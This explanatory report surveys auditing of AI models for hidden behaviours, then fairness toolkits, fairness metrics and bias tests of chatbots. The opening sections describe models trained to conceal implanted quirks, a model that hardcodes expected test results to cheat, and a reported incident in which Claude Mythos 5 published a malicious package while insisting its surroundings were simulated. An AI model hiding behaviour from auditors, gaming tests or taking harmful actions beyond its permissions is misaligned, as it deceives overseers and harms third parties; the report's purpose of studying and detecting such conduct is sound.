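The success rates probably overstate what an agent could do in a real audit, where nobody would be there to pick the correct guess out of ten. Every model in the benchmark also had a behaviour to find, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

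### How the training affected the results

The easiest models to audit were those trained on documents, with supervised fine-tuning for concealment. The agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on them, averaged over all the tools. The hardest were those trained on conversations, with KTO for concealment, where it succeeded in 22.2%. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

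The best tool, scaffolded text completion, leads mainly because of its results on models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning and 82.6% on those with KTO. The four groups of models are the same size, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that text completion suits models that learned from documents because it resembles their training. An auditor who doesn't know where a flaw came from can't assume that text completion will resemble the training that caused it.

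The effect of tools that use activations also depended on how the model was trained. On models trained on documents and then given supervised fine-tuning, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. The team had tuned its tools on 12 models with supervised fine-tuning and included those models in the results, which may explain part of the difference.

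### From evidence to a correct finding

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether the tools' output contained good evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

First, agents didn't use the tools enough, or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped because it took over this work from the agent.

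Tools could also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri raised the agent's successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on models that give in to users who are wrong, but lowered them from 60 to 37 of 64 on models that withhold information to protect animals. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

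Finally, agents drew the wrong conclusions from good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook the cheerfulness for flattery.

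When an agent did follow up on good evidence, the gain could be large. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. In the version with document training and supervised fine-tuning, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with scaffolded prefilling, which requires no activations.

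The agent's ability may account for much of the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models available in late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. A stronger agent might make better use of the same oracle or autoencoder output, but it might also get more from plain chat.

### Testing explanations of natural behaviour

Nobody knows the true causes of behaviour that arises in ordinary training, unlike behaviour that researchers deliberately implant in a model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test possible causes by editing prompts. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of which came from real conversations with chatbots. An AI model flags unexpected behaviour, and an agent then edits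 the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find out what causes that behaviour. A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the function returns values from 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

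Such experiments provide ground truth for a prediction test. A second agent reads the original transcript and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the test includes only edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. The agent may also call one tool that reads activations, up to five times. If the tool's output explains the behaviour, the predictions should improve.

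They didn't improve. The table gives the AUROC for three different predictors on 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

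The result was the same with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls didn't change it, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to find better prompts and settings for each tool. The authors had no obvious reason to want this outcome, since all four had worked on activation oracles and three on natural-language autoencoders.

The tools changed the predictions, but made them worse about as often as better. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt under test and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated this causal link for only three of the 479 edits that actually changed the behaviour. Looser hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already read in the transcript.

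Some descriptions were misleading. In a task about the streaming service Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

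### How far the two kinds of test apply

Implanted behaviour may be easier to find than natural behaviour. Narrow training of the kind used in AuditBench leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt. An auditor can look for concepts that are active but never mentioned in the conversation, and this works well for models that hide a secret word. With natural behaviour, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name of an input, and nothing in the activations stands out. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tool help in auditing games but not in their test.

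However, CHIVE doesn't test whether a tool can discover anything, because the predictor is given both the behaviour and the edit to consider. An auditor with this information could just run the edit, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. The tools might still be useful earlier, for suggesting what to investigate.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this would help much when the behaviour is already visible. They took four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour, and described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. In every case, each model included the published cause in its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But the test covered only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. Karvonen and colleagues also accept that finding an unknown quirk, as AuditBench requires, is a different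 task.

CHIVE's choice of cases may also favour reading the transcript. Its agent chooses edits after reading the text, so a cause that leaves no clue there is unlikely to enter the dataset. The test also excludes rare behaviour and anything that a clean edit can't isolate. An auditor would most want to read the activations in these missing cases, where the tool's reports are also hard to check.

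Editing the prompt is the better way to explain a visible behaviour if the auditor can rerun the model. For finding unknown behaviours, the evidence favours using many varied prompts, with activation tools as an extra source of leads.

### Use in laboratories

Anthropic has used natural-language autoencoders to audit its own models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts in English. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The same audit found signs that the model recognised some tests without saying so, but there is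 no comparable confirmation of this.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which used such tools on behaviour that nobody had implanted. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public site for downloading Python code, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic had accepted that the model believed this. It now thinks it relied too heavily on the model's statements.

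The strongest evidence against those statements came from editing the transcript and rerunning the model. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise it as real. According to Anthropic, analysis of the model's activations "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. The methods included natural-language autoencoders, and noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* notes that Anthropic lists their false claims as a limitation.

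Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of its tests had combined signs of a simulation with signs of a real system in an exercise with no permitted solution. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

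## How do fairness tools measure discrimination, and what does a pass mean?

A fairness toolkit compares a system's decisions across groups. It needs much less access than the tools for auditing language models. Usually it needs only a table with a row for each person, listing their group, the system's decision and a label (the recorded correct answer, such as whether a borrower repaid). Three widely used open-source toolkits date from 2018: AI Fairness 360 from IBM, Fairlearn from Microsoft and Aequitas from the University of Chicago. They mainly handle yes-or-no decisions, so chatbots that write free text need other tests.

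### What the toolkits take in and compute

Aequitas asks for the least. According to its documentation, DSSG's *Welcome to Aequitas*, it needs labels only for measures based on errors. Without them, it can still compare how often a system selects people from each group. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, explain how the toolkit decides whether a group passes. It divides the group's rate by the rate for a reference group and checks that

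$$\tau \le \frac{\text{rate}_g}{\text{rate}_{\text{ref}}} \le \frac{1}{\tau}$$

With the usual τ of 0.8, ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 pass on every measure. The default reference group is the largest one, which may not be the historically advantaged one. For example, African-Americans are the largest racial group in the documentation's sample data, which comes from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.

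Fairlearn's assessment functions need only the same table. A user can split any performance measure by group and take the difference or ratio between groups (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023, *Fairlearn*). AI Fairness 360 also requires the model's input features, the outcome that counts as favourable and the group that counts as privileged. It launched with more than 71 metrics (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018, *AI Fairness 360*), some of which use the features to check whether similar individuals receive similar outcomes. All three toolkits now also include algorithms for reducing disparities.

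Fairlearn is more actively maintained than AI Fairness 360 or Aequitas. Its version 0.14.0 came out on 7 June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn* listing. The latest version of AI Fairness 360 came out in April 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360* listing, and was still the newest on PyPI in October 2026. Aequitas has had no release since January 2024, according to Snyk's *aequitas* listing, though Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded changes to its code in January 2026. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) found that developers were actively maintaining only 20 of 62 fairness projects. An old toolkit still calculates its metrics correctly, but it may not run on newer software. For example, the instructions for AI Fairness 360 list support for Python only up to version 3.11, while Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* notes add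 support for version 3.13.

### Four definitions and one example

Suppose a hiring model screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. According to the company's records, 50 applicants from A and 20 from B are qualified. In both groups, the model accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. It therefore accepts 40 + 5 = 45 people from A and 16 + 8 = 24 from B.

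Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. If Ŷ = 1 means that the model selects someone and G is the person's group, then

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid G=B)$$

The four-fifths rule is a looser version. US agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for evidence that a hiring procedure has an adverse impact on a group. It requires a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8 for every group:

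$$\frac{P(\hat Y=1 \mid G=g)}{\max_h P(\hat Y=1 \mid G=h)} \ge 0.8$$

Equalised odds takes qualifications into account. With Y = 1 for a qualified applicant and Y = 0 for an unqualified one, it requires

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, G=B)$$

for both values of y. In other words, qualified applicants have the same chance of acceptance in each group, and so do unqualified ones.

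Equal precision starts from the decision. Among the people the model selects, the same share should be qualified in each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, G=B)$$

Calibration applies a similar idea to scores. In its strict form, 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 should be qualified, whichever group they belong to.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
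| Selection rate | 45/100 = 45% | 24/100 = 24% | 0.53 |
| Qualified applicants accepted (true positive rate) | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% | 1.00 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted (false positive rate) | 5/50 = 10% | 8/80 = 10% | 1.00 |
| Accepted applicants who are qualified (precision) | 40/45 = 89% | 16/24 = 67% | 0.75 |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly and fails the other tests. At 0.53, its selection-rate ratio is far below four-fifths.

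Readers of an audit report also have to check how the tool defines each measure. In Aequitas, Saleiro and colleagues use "statistical parity" to mean that each group makes up an equal share of the people selected, whereas most authors use it to mean equal selection rates. If a system selects 45% of 900 men and 45% of 100 women, the selection rates are equal, but Aequitas's statistical parity compares 45 women with 405 men and gives a ratio of 0.11.

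### Why the measures conflict

The mixed result in the table follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified people the model accepts and f the share of unqualified people it accepts. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

If a model accepts 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in every group, its precision (the share of accepted people who are qualified) still depends on how many people in the group are qualified. Precision is 89% in a group where half are qualified and 67% in a group where 20% are. Alexandra Chouldechova used this relationship in 2017 to prove that a model can't have both equal error rates and equal precision across groups that differ in their share of qualified people. The main exception is a model that never accepts an unqualified person, since its precision is 100% in every group.

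Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores in 2016. If a score is calibrated in the strict sense, the average score in a group equals p. Suppose that qualified people have the same average score x in both groups, and unqualified people the same average score y. Then in each group

$$p = px + (1-p)y, \quad\text{so}\quad p(1-x) = (1-p)y$$

Two different values of p can satisfy this only if x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the model predicts perfectly. So if two groups have different values of p and the predictions are imperfect, the average calibrated score must differ between the groups for qualified people, unqualified people or both.

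In the hiring example, the company could improve one measure by changing whom it accepts from group B. The table leaves group A unchanged.

| Aim | Qualified accepted from B | Unqualified accepted from B | Selection-rate ratio | Precision in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0.53 | 67% |
| Equal precision | 16 of 20 (80%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 0.40 | 89% |
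| Four-fifths ratio | 20 of 20 (100%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 0.80 | 56% |
| Equal selection rates | 20 of 20 (100%) | 25 of 80 (31%) | 1.00 | 44% |

Equal precision makes the selection-rate ratio worse. Precision falls in the last two rows even though they assume that the company finds every qualified applicant in B. The company could instead reach a ratio of four-fifths by selecting only 30 people from A, but it would then accept at most 60% of A's qualified applicants, compared with 80% of B's.

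The theorems concern exact equality, so they don't imply that every system must fail an audit. If 45 of B's applicants were qualified instead of 20, the same model would have a selection-rate ratio of 0.92 and a precision ratio of 0.98. Every measure in the first table would then fall between 0.8 and 1.25.

### What the theorems leave to judgement

A dispute over COMPAS made the conflict famous. US courts use its scores, which run from 1 to 10, when they assess defendants. The news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores in 2016. *Fairness in KI-Systemen* (Strotherm, Müller and colleagues, 2023) recounts that COMPAS made about as many errors for Black defendants as for white ones, but it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often and more often wrongly rated white defendants low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the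 same chance of reoffending for both groups. The two sides had chosen different measures of fairness. Because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, no imperfect tool could have satisfied both measures exactly.

The choice of fairness measure depends on whom an error would harm. Saleiro and colleagues advise looking at false positives when a decision hurts people, as in sentencing, and at false negatives when it helps them, as with housing assistance. But there are two ways to measure false positives. For a score that predicts reoffending, one is the share of people who would not reoffend who get a high score, and the other is the share of people with a high score who would not reoffend. A defendant may care most about the first, while a judge who reads the score may care most about the second.

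The choice of measure can also depend on why the groups differ and whether the employer should correct for it, which neither theorem settles. Someone who thinks B has fewer qualified applicants because of worse schools may want the employer to offset this, and so prefer demographic parity. Another person may prefer equalised odds because they think an employer should answer only for its own decisions.

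### How certain a measured gap is

The hiring example has a gap of 21 percentage points between the selection rates. If the 200 applicants are a sample of the people the model will screen, the long-run gap could be larger or smaller. An approximate 95% interval is

$$0.45 - 0.24 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{100} + \frac{0.24\times0.76}{100}} = 0.21 \pm 0.13$$

or roughly 8 to 34 points. The corresponding interval for the ratio runs from about 0.35 to 0.80. So although 0.53 looks like a clear failure of the four-fifths rule, 200 applicants are barely enough to show that the true ratio is below the threshold.

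A pass can be even less certain. The model accepted 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, but group B had only 20 such applicants. The 95% interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from about 21 points in favour of A to 21 points in favour of B. A model can therefore get a perfect result on equalised odds and still seriously discriminate against qualified applicants. How many records or queries an auditor needs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting.

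A report that gives only a ratio and a verdict doesn't show this uncertainty. Since *v0.10.0*, released in 2023, Fairlearn's main assessment function has been able to estimate it by bootstrapping. Bootstrapping draws many new samples from the audit data, with replacement, and recalculates the measure for each. The spread of the results gives an interval without a separate formula for every measure.

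### Overlapping groups

A system can pass fairness tests for sex and ethnicity separately but fail when the two are combined. In this made-up example, the selection rate is 45% for men, women, white people and Black people.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
| Black | 15 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
| Total | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 90 of 200 |

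If a system selects White women and Black men at half the rate of White men and Black women, an audit that checks race and sex separately can still report ratios of 1.0. Real systems have shown similar disparities. Strotherm and colleagues describe a study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph had the highest error rates for Black women.

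Checking every combination of race, sex and age quickly leaves some groups too small for reliable results. The COMPAS sample in the Aequitas documentation has 7,214 people in six racial groups, two sexes and three age bands, which makes 36 combinations. Only 18 of those people are Native American, an average of three for each combination of sex and age. In a group of three, one different decision changes the selection rate by 33 percentage points. An auditor testing all 36 groups at the conventional 5% significance level should also expect about two false alarms even if the system treats everyone alike. A feature list for AI Fairness 360, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, includes a method of searching for badly affected subgroups, so the auditor doesn't have to name them all in advance. The auditor still needs to check any subgroup found this way on new data, because a search through enough combinations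 will find a large gap by chance.

### When the protected attribute is missing

To use any of these group measures, the auditor must know who belongs to which group. Companies often lack this information. For example, US law generally bars lenders from asking about race on applications for credit other than home loans. Auditors can ask people directly, but this takes time, and the answers may come from an unrepresentative minority. They can also infer group membership from other data. A common method in US lending estimates race from a person's surname and address, using census data.

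Errors in the inference tend to hide disparities. Suppose the auditor of the hiring model guesses each applicant's group and is right for 80% of the people in A and 80% of those in B. The 100 people labelled A then include 20 from B, and the reverse. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the model's decisions, the selection rates become

$$0.8\times45\% + 0.2\times24\% = 40.8\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2\times45\% + 0.8\times24\% = 28.2\%$$

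The gap shrinks from 21 to 12.6 percentage points, and the ratio rises from 0.53 to 0.69. If the guesses were right for only 68% of people, the ratio would reach 0.80, and the same model would pass the four-fifths rule.

An audit can also exaggerate a disparity if it infers people's group from their addresses, because this method recognises members of a minority most easily in segregated neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are poorer and a lender rejects more of their residents, the measured disparity will be larger than the true disparity for the group as a whole. An auditor can correct for such errors only with a sample of people whose group is known, ideally drawn from the same applicants.

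### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

The more measures a toolkit offers, the easier it is to find one that a model passes. The company in the hiring example could publish its error rates and truthfully say that the model treats qualified applicants equally, while a critic with the same data could publish the ratio of 0.53.

Small changes of presentation can also turn a pass into a fail. If a model accepts 90% of qualified men and 80% of qualified women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89, which passes. The corresponding rejection rates are 10% and 20%, and their ratio of 2.0 fails by a wide margin. Differences and ratios can also give conflicting results. Selection rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point but have a ratio of 0.5.

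Averages can hide a problem. The average odds difference, a metric in AI Fairness 360, is the mean of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. If a model's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points lower for qualified women than for qualified men, but 10 points higher for unqualified women than for unqualified men, the gaps cancel and the metric is zero. Yet the model distinguishes qualified from unqualified people less well among women than among men, which is the kind of flaw equalised odds should reveal.

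An auditor can guard against this by naming the measure, the groups, the reference group and the threshold before seeing any results. Publishing the underlying counts also helps, because readers can then calculate rates the company left out. All the rates in PyPI's *Aequitas* listing come from four counts per group: the qualified people accepted and rejected, and the unqualified people accepted and rejected.

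### What a disparity says about its cause and legality

A selection-rate ratio of 0.53 can have different causes. In the hiring example, the model treats equally qualified people alike, and the whole difference comes from the number of applicants recorded as qualified. But if each group had 50 qualified applicants, a model that accepted only 20 of those in B, plus four unqualified applicants from B, would also select 24 people from that group. An auditor with no labels couldn't tell the two cases apart.

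Labels help only if they are right, and Strotherm and colleagues point out that a label is often a human judgement, such as a past recruiter's decision to hire or reject someone. Suppose recruiters had wrongly recorded ten qualified applicants from B as unqualified, and the model accepts one of them, in line with its 10% acceptance rate for applicants labelled unqualified. It has then accepted 17 of B's 30 truly qualified applicants, or 57%, compared with 80% for A. A fairness toolkit would still report identical error rates for the two groups, because it compares the model's decisions with the incorrect labels.

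Weerts and colleagues cite a similar case in US healthcare, where a system for choosing patients for extra care was less likely to select Black patients than white patients of similar health. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who uncovered this in 2019, traced it to the label. The system predicted healthcare costs, and less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. An audit that used costs as the correct answer could have missed the problem.

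A fairness metric alone can't establish whether an employer has broken US employment law. The law distinguishes disparate treatment, where an employer treats someone differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Poland, 2022) notes that disparate impact isn't unlawful by itself. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, which no fairness metric measures. Passing doesn't prove legality either, since an employer who rejects one woman because of her sex may break the law even if men and women are selected at equal rates.

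Adjusting a system to pass a fairness metric can itself create a legal problem. One of Fairlearn's algorithms sets a separate score threshold for each group, but since 1991 US law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores for employment tests by race or sex. Weerts and colleagues avoid legal terms in Fairlearn's documentation, citing a paper in which Watkins, McKenna and Chen argue that the four-fifths rule "is not disparate impact". They also say that no toolkit can guarantee fairness. The rule's ratio of selection rates can still help identify cases to investigate, and New York City's hiring law requires companies to publish it.

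### How practitioners use the toolkits

The people who run fairness toolkits make the choices that determine what a pass means. Before releasing Aequitas, Saleiro and colleagues gave it to data scientists and policymakers to use on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many metrics and too little guidance on which one suited their problem. The team responded with a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads users to a metric.

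The most detailed observations come from *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022). The 11 practitioners who completed the study had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each used data on about 650 Portuguese students to build a model that decided which students needed extra tutoring. They then spent half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one and tried to assess their model with it, thinking aloud as they worked.

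Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of these tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. None of the seven considered whether other features might act as substitutes. Removing or ignoring sex often fails because features such as working hours correlate with it, as they did in Barach's hiring experiment. Deleting the attribute from the records also makes it impossible to measure the disparity.

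The toolkits influenced which problem people solved. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to suit the toolkits. Many also copied code directly from the toolkits' examples. Code copied from an example written for another dataset keeps that example's choice of fairness measure and groups.

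Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, in which 56 people completed at least one section. Only five of the 31 who answered a question about their organisation said it had a defined process for dealing with fairness. Fourteen of the 24 who finished the survey said they would look for the fastest available solution. The samples are small and self-selected, and people who gave up may have known less about fairness than those who finished. The study also predates the AI systems that now write much routine code, so users today may take their examples from a chatbot instead of a tutorial.

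People without technical training may have to approve a system based on a fairness report. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) gave such people an online dashboard with four fairness metrics and asked them to judge synthetic data. Participants' actual understanding of the metrics differed from how well they thought they understood them. Some rushed through the tasks, and their answers had no consequences, so people making a real decision might take more care. But the dashboard was also simpler than most toolkits. Its designers had picked the metrics that seemed most relevant, while AI Fairness 360 offers more than 71.

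## How is fairness tested in chatbots and other language models?

Fairness toolkits need a decision about each person and a record of that person's group, and a chatbot may provide neither. If a user asks for help with a salary negotiation, the chatbot replies in free text, not with a decision that could be counted in a selection rate. Nobody has recorded the user's sex or ethnicity either, though a name, dialect or earlier message may hint at it.

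OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) separates fairness towards the user from fairness towards third parties, such as applicants whose CVs a model ranks. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends testing a system under different designs and inputs instead of setting fixed targets, such as a selection-rate ratio of 0.8, because developers of general-purpose models can't foresee every use.

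### Questions with a known unbiased answer

*BBQ* (2021) introduced the best-known set of such questions, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, with 58,492 multiple-choice examples built around documented stereotypes. In one item, a 72-year-old takes a seat at the back of a concert hall while their grandson asks for one at the front. Asked who was hearing impaired, the model must choose between the grandson, the 72-year-old and "Not enough information".

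The passage doesn't give enough information to answer the question, so the third option should be correct. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which prints the item, gives the grandson as the desired answer. That would make sense only if another sentence identified him. BBQ does pair each ambiguous passage with a version that adds the missing fact, to test whether a stereotype overrides the evidence.

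For ambiguous passages, the bias score is

$$s = (1-a)\left(\frac{2b}{n}-1\right)$$

where a is the share of correct "unknown" answers, n is the number of answers that pick a person, and b is the number of those that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions with 80 "unknowns", 15 stereotyped answers and 5 that go against the stereotype. Its score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10 on the usual scale from −100 to 100.

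A model that guesses at random on the BBQ benchmark gets a bias score of about zero because its errors cancel out, so a low score means little unless the model's accuracy is also known. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) measures both accuracy and bias in small language models on this benchmark.

### Changing only the name on a CV

Paired tests apply the method of the landlord experiments to language models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran one on 14 models with 6,006 real postings for entry-level US jobs. For each posting, they made four pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to offering an applicant a phone interview.

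Only pairs with different outcomes affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the white-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Gao and colleagues tested gender in the same way on 13 of the models, using 48,048 pairs for each. The table shows six of these models, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean the model advanced white or male applicants more often.

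| Model and release date | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | +1.92 (+1.71 to +2.13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, November 2024 | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | −0.53 (−0.72 to −0.34) |
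| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to +0.35) |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and seven favoured Black names even after a correction for testing many models. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in training reversed the bias, but they didn't test this explanation. They also included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo.

Most of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest race gap, but it advances about 42% of applicants, so its selection-rate ratio is about 0.93. Claude 3 Haiku advances only a quarter, and its gender gap gives a ratio of about 0.79, just below the 0.8 threshold.

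A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, treated the two applicants differently in 12% of pairs, but the differences went almost equally in both directions, so the average gap was just 0.16 points. Some of these changes may be random, since hosted models can answer the same prompt differently even on their most predictable setting. Sending identical applications twice would help estimate how many changes are random.

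### How the prompt and the task change the result

Gao and colleagues used one short prompt throughout. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models which looked fair with simple prompts became biased when the prompt included realistic details, either a company's name, location and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white and female over male candidates. This happened in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models, even though every prompt told the model not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications, so reading it would not have exposed the bias.

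Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Two rewordings of the hiring instructions made no difference. But their prompts were minimal, so the models might still show bias when given the details Karvonen and Marks added.

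The order of candidates mattered at least as much as their names. When a model ranked four applicants, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, though the difference between the two effects was uncertain. An auditor who always lists the white applicant first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. Their reworded prompts at first seemed to lower the ratings of Black-named applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black-named and white-named applicants had different CVs, and the effect shrank to 0.01 once the comparison used the same CVs. The pair also planted disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their method would detect them. It recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50, but couldn't reliably distinguish planted effects of 0.10 or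 less from zero, so they could have missed small biases.

Changing the task can reverse the direction of a bias. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini advanced women more often than men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had the same model estimate salaries, and it gave the male version of a CV $899 more on average. The study made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and tested five models, each in the role of a regular recruiter and of a senior HR expert. The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

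The male and female versions also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 300 CVs in which only the name, title and pronouns differed. The estimate was still higher for men in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. A company that uses a model both to screen applicants and to suggest their pay would need to test both tasks.

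### Comparing answers in conversation

OpenAI's test gives a chatbot the same request, such as one for a fairytale, after different greetings, such as "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian". OpenAI then uses a second model to check whether the responses differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. The test uses a single request because an auditor can't replay a whole conversation under another name, since a different first answer may lead the user to write something else.

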